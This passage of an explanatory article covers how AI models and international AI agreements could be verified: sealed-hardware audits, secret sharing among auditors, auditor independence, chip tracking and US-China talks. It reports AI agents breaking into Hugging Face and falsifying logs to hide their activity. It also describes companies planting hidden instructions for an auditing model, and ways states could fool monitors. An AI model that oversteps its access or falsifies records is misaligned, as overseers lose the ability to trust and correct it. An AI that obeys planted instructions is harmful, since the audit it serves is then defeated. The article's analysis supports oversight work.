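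He also gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the same files. It agreed with every answer about the papers but disagreed at least partly with 11 of the others. In one project it found that the source files were empty shells, although the auditing model had called the code complete. In another, the auditing model had reported insecure home-made cryptography that Gemini CLI could not find. Gemini CLI used the same underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's would be. Rowstron inspected the surprising answers about the papers himself, but did not check every statement.

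Even with a valid attestation, a verdict is therefore only as reliable as the model that produces it. In the prototype, the owner of the files also supplies the account for the auditing model and can say which model it prefers. A company with something to hide could choose a model that is easy to fool.

The company could also hide instructions to the auditing model in its files. Rowstron accepts that he cannot prevent this and relies on the signed record, which would prove the attempt if the matter came to court. This may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but somebody first has to become suspicious, and only the company can decrypt the full log.

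The experiment did not test the sealed hardware. Rowstron's processor did not support the necessary protection, so he simulated it. The auditing model ran on Google's servers, which received parts of the code. The more recent *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) suggests that this gap can be closed. It describes a system that runs open models on a real H100 in its protected mode, with a second model from a different company supervising them. But open models small enough for one chip may judge less well.

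### Splitting a secret among auditors

Secure multi-party computation removes the need to trust a chip maker. It splits each secret number into shares held by different computers, and no single share reveals anything about the number.

Suppose three auditors have to multiply a secret weight, 7, by a secret test input, 5. The developer picks a random straight line with the value 7 at zero, such as 7 + 3x, and gives each auditor one point on it. The values at 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. The author of the test does the same with 5 + 2x, which gives 7, 9 and 11. Many lines pass through a single point, so no auditor can work out either secret alone. Each auditor multiplies its two numbers, and the results are 70, 117 and 176. These lie on a quadratic curve whose value at zero is the product of the secrets, and three points are enough to find it:

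3 × 70 − 3 × 117 + 176 = 35

In practice the arithmetic wraps round at a large prime, so the size of a share gives no hint about the secret.

Two auditors who compare notes can reconstruct both lines, so this version is safe against only one dishonest auditor. To protect the secrets against t colluding auditors, the developer needs a curve of degree t instead of a line. The product then has degree 2t, and finding its value at zero takes 2t + 1 points. The number of auditors, n, must therefore satisfy

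n ≥ 2t + 1

so five auditors can tolerate two colluders.

This assumes that every auditor does its own arithmetic correctly. If up to t auditors may submit false numbers, the classical designs need at least 3t + 1 auditors in total, the same limit as for validators on a ledger, so a group of five can tolerate only one. Other designs keep the secrets safe even if four of the five collude, but any single auditor can halt the test.

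The method is slow for large models because the auditors must exchange new shares after each round of multiplications, and a language model needs many rounds for every token. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists it among the techniques that OpenMined draws on, but both pilots with AI developers used sealed hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues write that when researchers used the method to certify the make-up of training data, the verifier had to take part every time. By contrast, any number of people can later check a signed report from a chip.

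### Five auditors and one source of money

Whether five auditors are safer than one depends on why they might cheat. Suppose each is corrupt with a probability of 10 per cent. If these risks are independent, the probability that at least three are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent. But if all five depend on the same client, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the client's money sways them, it sways all of them together. The probability of a corrupt majority is then 10 per cent, the same as with one auditor.

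| Corrupt auditors needed to break the guarantee | Independent risks | One influence on all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

The first row applies if every auditor gets a full copy of the weights, because any one of them could then steal the model. The third row applies to a majority vote, and to a model split among five auditors so that any three could reconstruct it.

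If each of the five auditors is independently corrupt with a probability of 10 per cent, the chance of a corrupt majority is 0.9 per cent. Even a 2 per cent chance that the client sways all five, with the auditors otherwise independent as before, raises it to 2.8 per cent. Adding two more auditors with the same client would leave most of that risk in place.

### When firms pay their own inspectors

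Good evidence on this kind of influence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment to test what would happen if the auditors no longer depended on the plants.

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, 233 of the plants came under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

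Duflo and colleagues found that under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new rules, auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants got a false certificate of compliance. The plants then reduced their pollution. They probably saw less reason to clean up when they could rely on a favourable report.

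The experiment changed several things at once, so the main result does not show how much each change contributed. For example, random assignment without repeat measurements might have had a much smaller effect.

The central problem carries over to AI, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. Some of the remedies are harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, whereas only a few laboratories build the most capable models and few organisations can test them, so there would be few possible pairings to assign at random. A second inspector can also measure a plant's pollution and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no comparable measure of whether a model is safe.

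Checks may be easier to repeat for AI than for chimney emissions, which may change between visits. A second auditor can rerun the same questions on the same weights in a sealed machine and compare the scores. Property attestation also makes the fraud that was common in Gujarat much harder, because an auditor cannot simply write down a better number than the machine produced. The auditor could still please the client by choosing easy tests or describing a poor score favorably. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose both the auditor and the tests, and the auditor's fee should not depend on the result.

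The 2026 pilot met some of these conditions. The evaluators brought tests that Google had not seen. However, the procedure lets the developer choose which model to offer, and Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller ones. The people involved were also not fully independent of Google. Trask lists affiliations with both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders, although it credits the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving with the long-term support behind this work. None of this suggests that anyone distorted the results, and OpenMined's software is open source, so outsiders can inspect it.

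### Access that a developer can refuse

None of these methods works unless the developer agrees to take part. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to the Financial Times, which Ticong cites, the decision caused concern within the institute and the British government.

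In the United States, the standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of both the developer and the evaluator, and it expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Better technology may persuade more developers to take part, because it removes one good reason to refuse, the risk of exposing the weights. It does not help when a developer would rather not know or publish the result.

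### From the tested model to the one in use

An audit covers only the weights that the developer loaded into the sealed machine, and the developer could serve customers a different version.

The hash in a signed report can connect the audited model to the one the provider serves. If the auditor publishes the hash, the provider can attest that its servers loaded weights with the same hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe similar chains, in which one signed record covers a model's fine-tuning and another covers an answer from the resulting model. An evaluation record can be linked in the same way. Each link depends on a chip to sign it, so one stolen signing key could be enough to forge a link.

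The hash changes whenever the developer updates or quantises the model, even if its behaviour stays almost the same. A developer that releases an update every few weeks would need a new audit each time, or a rule about which changes are too small to require one. The auditor would also have to test the model with the provider's system prompt and filters, and the signed report would have to cover them.

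Without a signed link, an auditor can send the same prompts to the sealed model and to the public service and compare the answers statistically. The auditor should not use its secret questions for this, because the provider would see them. It can write new ones and keep the secret set for the next audit.

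## Rival states verifying an AI agreement

A state can order chip makers, data-centre operators and spies to help it deceive an auditor, which a company usually cannot do. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs, or to test their most capable models before releasing them. Each would fear that the other might secretly break the agreement and pull ahead, and each could use its own technology industry to cheat.

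Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examine how inspectors could check such an agreement. They consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, which spares universities and home users from inspection. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

- The state trained and ran its declared models in the way it claims.
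- Those models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- The state has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Proofs and attestations help mainly with the first two, and the training blueprint, with its network device, also addresses the third. But a state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 99 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the state will build a hidden data centre and face a 30 per cent chance of getting caught.

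### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | New hardware needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their work, or refuse to run forbidden work | Perhaps replacements for existing AI chips | Unsolved technical and security problems |
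| Network taps | Recorded traffic between chips does not fit the declared work | Taps; the strongest version also needs redesigned networking parts | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other readings suggest undeclared work | Sensors and secure computers to analyse the readings | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | None | Could start soon |
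| Interviews with staff | Employees contradict one another or reveal something by accident | None | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking reveal violations | None | States already do this |

Security features inside the chips would give the most detailed view of what the chips do, but the current ones are probably too easy to break. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers often cannot fix such flaws in finished chips, and replacing 4 million chips, roughly what NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

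Taps and sensors can be added to existing data centres. The sensors provide an estimate of how much computing the chips have done, which is compared with the total for all the declared work. If a state declares a million NVIDIA H100 chips and the sensors are accurate to within 5 per cent, it could hide the work of 50,000 chips. At a realistic 400 trillion operations a second each, those 50,000 chips could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about 22 days.

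The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, and they work better the more people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 94 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. A state could choose a small team of loyal engineers and watch them closely, and AI systems that write code may let it use fewer engineers.

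Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, but the last three seem less so. A security service that frightens employees into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably makes foreign spying harder too. The layers also reinforce one another, because a state needs technicians to tamper with chips or sensors, and any of them might reveal it.

### What is ready and what is not

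Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, using published research. Some have different ratings for simple and advanced versions. The scale runs from methods that already work to ideas that nobody knows how to build:

- **Deployable now:** physical inspections, power readings, cloud companies' billing records, export controls.
- **Near-term:** a registry of advanced chips, software that estimates where a chip is.
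- **Requires research and development:** tamper-resistant counters inside chips, proofs of training, attestation that can withstand a hostile state, off-switches built into chips.
- **Speculative:** training runs that cannot start until several governments have signed a cryptographic approval.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. Physical inspection is an exception, but it reveals little about what the chips in a data centre are computing. Inspectors can count the chips, but they can't tell by looking whether the chips are training a permitted model or a forbidden one.

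In one set of tests, software recognised AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy. Those tests involved ordinary users, and nobody has systematically tried the method on people who disguise their work. The method also cannot show whether a training run complies with a treaty that permits some training.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and another four years before enough chips had them. If the work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the controls would come into wide use between late 2031 and early 2034. The estimate assumes that leading chip companies do the work. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main designs, a separate processor that supervises an AI chip, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected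 for such hardware in general.

Some of the ratings may already be too pessimistic. Ansari writes that confidential computing on graphics chips does not yet work across several chips, but Asad and Grunseid protected eight at once in their tests. That is still far fewer than the thousands needed to train a leading model.

### Data centres that nobody declared

Proofs cover only the computations that a state declares. A state could supply valid proofs for ten data centres and train a forbidden model in an eleventh.

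Inspectors would have to find an undeclared data center by physical means. They could use satellite images to look for construction and waste heat, but a state could put its chips underground or in a building that resembles a factory. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would draw roughly 7 megawatts, which is not unusual for an industrial site. Inspectors could also trace payments, question suppliers of cooling equipment, and visit suspicious sites.

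Tracking the chips is more promising, because few factories can make them. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen factories produced chips of the relevant generations in 2023. Inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory, then check at random that they are still where their owners say. To cheat, a state would have to steal recorded chips, build a secret factory, or use chips it owned before the agreement. The millions of older chips are the hardest to account for, and their number grows each year that there is no registry.

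A registered chip could help prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within four milliseconds must come from within 600 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

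However, the delay shows only where the signing key is. A state could extract the key, as in TEE.fail, and use it at a declared site to answer the server's questions while the chip runs somewhere else.

Training can also be spread over many small sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and Ansari says it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them. If it can, satellites and network taps will become less useful. Tracking specialised AI chips would still help, unless consumer electronics are good enough to do the training.

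### Whose chips can both sides trust?

An American inspector would not trust a report signed by a Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre, because the manufacturer could have given the state a copy of the signing key. China would have the same worry about NVIDIA chips in the United States, and would also worry that an American off-switch could disable NVIDIA chips in its own data centres. Ansari considers such remote controls speculative for political reasons, even if engineers can build them.

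If the inspectors supply a separate monitoring device, the host has to make sure it can't be used to steal model weights or sabotage the data centre, and if the host supplies it, the inspectors have to make sure its readings are accurate.

#### Open designs

Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public design for each monitoring device, perhaps developed jointly. Experts from each country could search it for flaws, and neither would have to accept the other's word about what the device is meant to do.

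The states would still need to confirm that the finished device matches the design. A laboratory can remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph the circuits, but Baker and colleagues say that comparing those images with the original design is an unsolved problem. Even if inspectors find the approved security circuit on a chip, it might be a decoy that does not control the rest of the chip. A public design also helps anyone trying to fool the device. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors might keep some details of their methods secret, but the host would then have to accept something it could not examine.

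An open design is realistic for a sensor or a small security processor, but much less so for an AI chip with 80 billion transistors, whose maker regards the design as a trade secret.

#### Random selection

Inspectors can examine only a sample of the devices, because taking one apart usually destroys it. They should choose the sample after delivery, so that the supplier cannot send good devices to the laboratory and altered ones to the data centre. Both countries can draw from the same pile, take some devices home to dismantle, and install the rest.

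If a supplier altered one device in 100, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. If it altered one in 10,000, the chance is only 3 per cent. Random selection is therefore likely to detect widespread tampering but to miss a few altered devices in important places.

A state could also build the same backdoor into every device, which Ansari regards as a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips. Every sample would then include an altered device, but the backdoor would be hard to recognise, particularly if nobody had noticed it in the approved design.

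#### Joint control of a room

A third approach is to put the checking computers in a room that both sides guard. The inspectors bring and operate computers they trust, while the host controls the walls, the cables and the door. The host sends in its model and training records, and the inspectors run the tests. Before anything leaves, the host checks that it contains only the agreed information, such as a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant". The host may also have to line the room with metal to block radio signals, and search the operators on their way out.

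Baker and colleagues call such a room a trusted cluster. It doesn't require a chip that both sides trust, because only the inspectors have to trust the computers, and the host relies on physical barriers. But the inspectors may have to rerun the host's work on a different kind of chip, which brings back the rounding problem. Simulating the host's chips exactly would take around 10,000 times as much computation, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed.

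Tests in the room also cover only the records the host brings into it. Sensors or taps are still needed to link those records to what happened in the data centre.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Arms control offers a precedent for checking an object whose design is secret. An inspector may need to know that an object marked for destruction is a real nuclear warhead, not a dummy, but the host will not let the inspector look inside.

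In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method, based on zero-knowledge proofs, for checking that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead. It sends a beam of neutrons through the object and counts how many come out at many points behind it. These counts depend on the materials inside, so seeing them would reveal too much about the design. The country being inspected therefore loads each detector with a secret starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total.

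Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. The host loads the detector with 700 neutrons at a point where a genuine warhead lets through 300, and with 550 at a point where it lets through 450. After the test, every detector shows about 1,000, so the inspector sees a flat pattern that contains no information about the design. If a dummy lets through 500 neutrons at the first point, that detector shows 1,200.

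The host could cheat by loading detectors to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the inspector also needs a reference warhead, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. The host prepares two sealed sets of detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set to use on the reference and which on the object. A host with a dummy passes only if the set made for the dummy ends up behind it, which happens half the time. The chance of passing ten rounds, each with fresh detectors, is about one in a thousand.

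The method can use detectors in which neutrons form visible bubbles, so no chip or software needs to handle the secret. Older designs put an electronic detector in a sealed box that shows only a green or red light, and both sides have to trust the electronics in the box.

### Why software is harder to control

Inspectors can test a secret model much as they test a secret warhead, learning only whether it passes. But AI has no equivalent of the bubble detector, which records neutrons in warhead inspections without using electronics. Running a model requires a computer, so at least one side has to trust complicated electronics.

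The larger difference from nuclear arms control is that model weights can be copied. Once inspectors have watched a warhead being dismantled, its plutonium cannot also be in another warhead. But if a state deletes a model's weights in front of inspectors, no test can show that it has not kept a copy, and the weights of Llama 3.1 405B fit on a single storage drive. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitored chips could keep a model's weights encrypted so that only other monitored chips can read them. This might prevent unmonitored use of a new model, but not of one whose weights have already been outside the system.

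A model can also change within hours. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training. A state whose model passed a safety test on Monday could have a more dangerous version by the end of the week. Inspectors would notice only if the state declared the new version or ran it where they were monitoring.

This is why Baker and colleagues track computing power rather than models. Chips are numerous, expensive and hard to make, so they are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. But they are also much more widely used. Undeclared plutonium is likely to be a violation, while thousands of undeclared AI chips are weaker evidence of one because they might be used for something like weather forecasting.

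Limits on computing also become outdated as AI methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves each year, a forbidden project that takes 50,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in five years.

### Is verification attainable?

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in verification. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on arms control while preparing for war with each other. They also admit that many of the technologies do not exist yet and that states could probably get around the technical layers today. Their plausible answers are much weaker evidence than a device that has survived attack by a foreign intelligence agency.

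Ansari presents Milton Mueller's objection as the strongest sceptical position. Mueller argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would require controlling computing in general, which he considers unrealistic at best. Other critics say the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, because small models can cause harm too. Developers can also train a large model in secret and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit.

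The two sides disagree less about the long run than it seems. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent violations of a fixed limit indefinitely, and they see verification as a way to gain time to understand the newest models and prepare defences. Mueller's argument is convincing against a permanent ban on a given ability, but less so against a limit on the few largest projects, which for now need huge numbers of specialised chips. The case for verification therefore depends on how long that need lasts. Ansari warns that chip making may stay concentrated only for about as long as the controls take to build, and China is investing heavily to end that concentration.

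Even with good verification, a state must decide how to respond to ambiguous results. A sensor may be faulty, or a company may have broken the rules without its government's knowledge. A state that treats every anomaly as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions, then moving on to focused inspections, a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers or partial penalties.

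### What the United States and China have said

The United States and China have so far announced talks about AI but no limits on it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026, which was to meet by November. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, describes its purpose as exchanging "views on risks and benefits". The countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's foreign ministry announced both measures, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

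Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said after the meeting that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

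None of these accounts mentions inspections, monitoring devices or any other way to verify a promise. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted shortly after the summit that the White House had not yet published its own account, so the public record was incomplete.

The military promise would be especially hard to verify. Inspecting the model, its data or its code would not reveal whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice. A military system may also need far fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues' methods are designed to detect.

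An incident channel can be useful without verification, because a state whose AI system has accidentally attacked a foreign hospital has good reason to say so before the other side retaliates. The state will still want the other side to believe the attack was an accident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Even an honest government could pass on false information if it relied on logs that an AI system had falsified. VOA notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 tried to hide their activity this way.

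Exchanging test methods comes closer to what a treaty would need, since inspectors cannot check that a model is safe enough until both sides agree on how to measure safety. But the two countries may not go much further. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations would allow.
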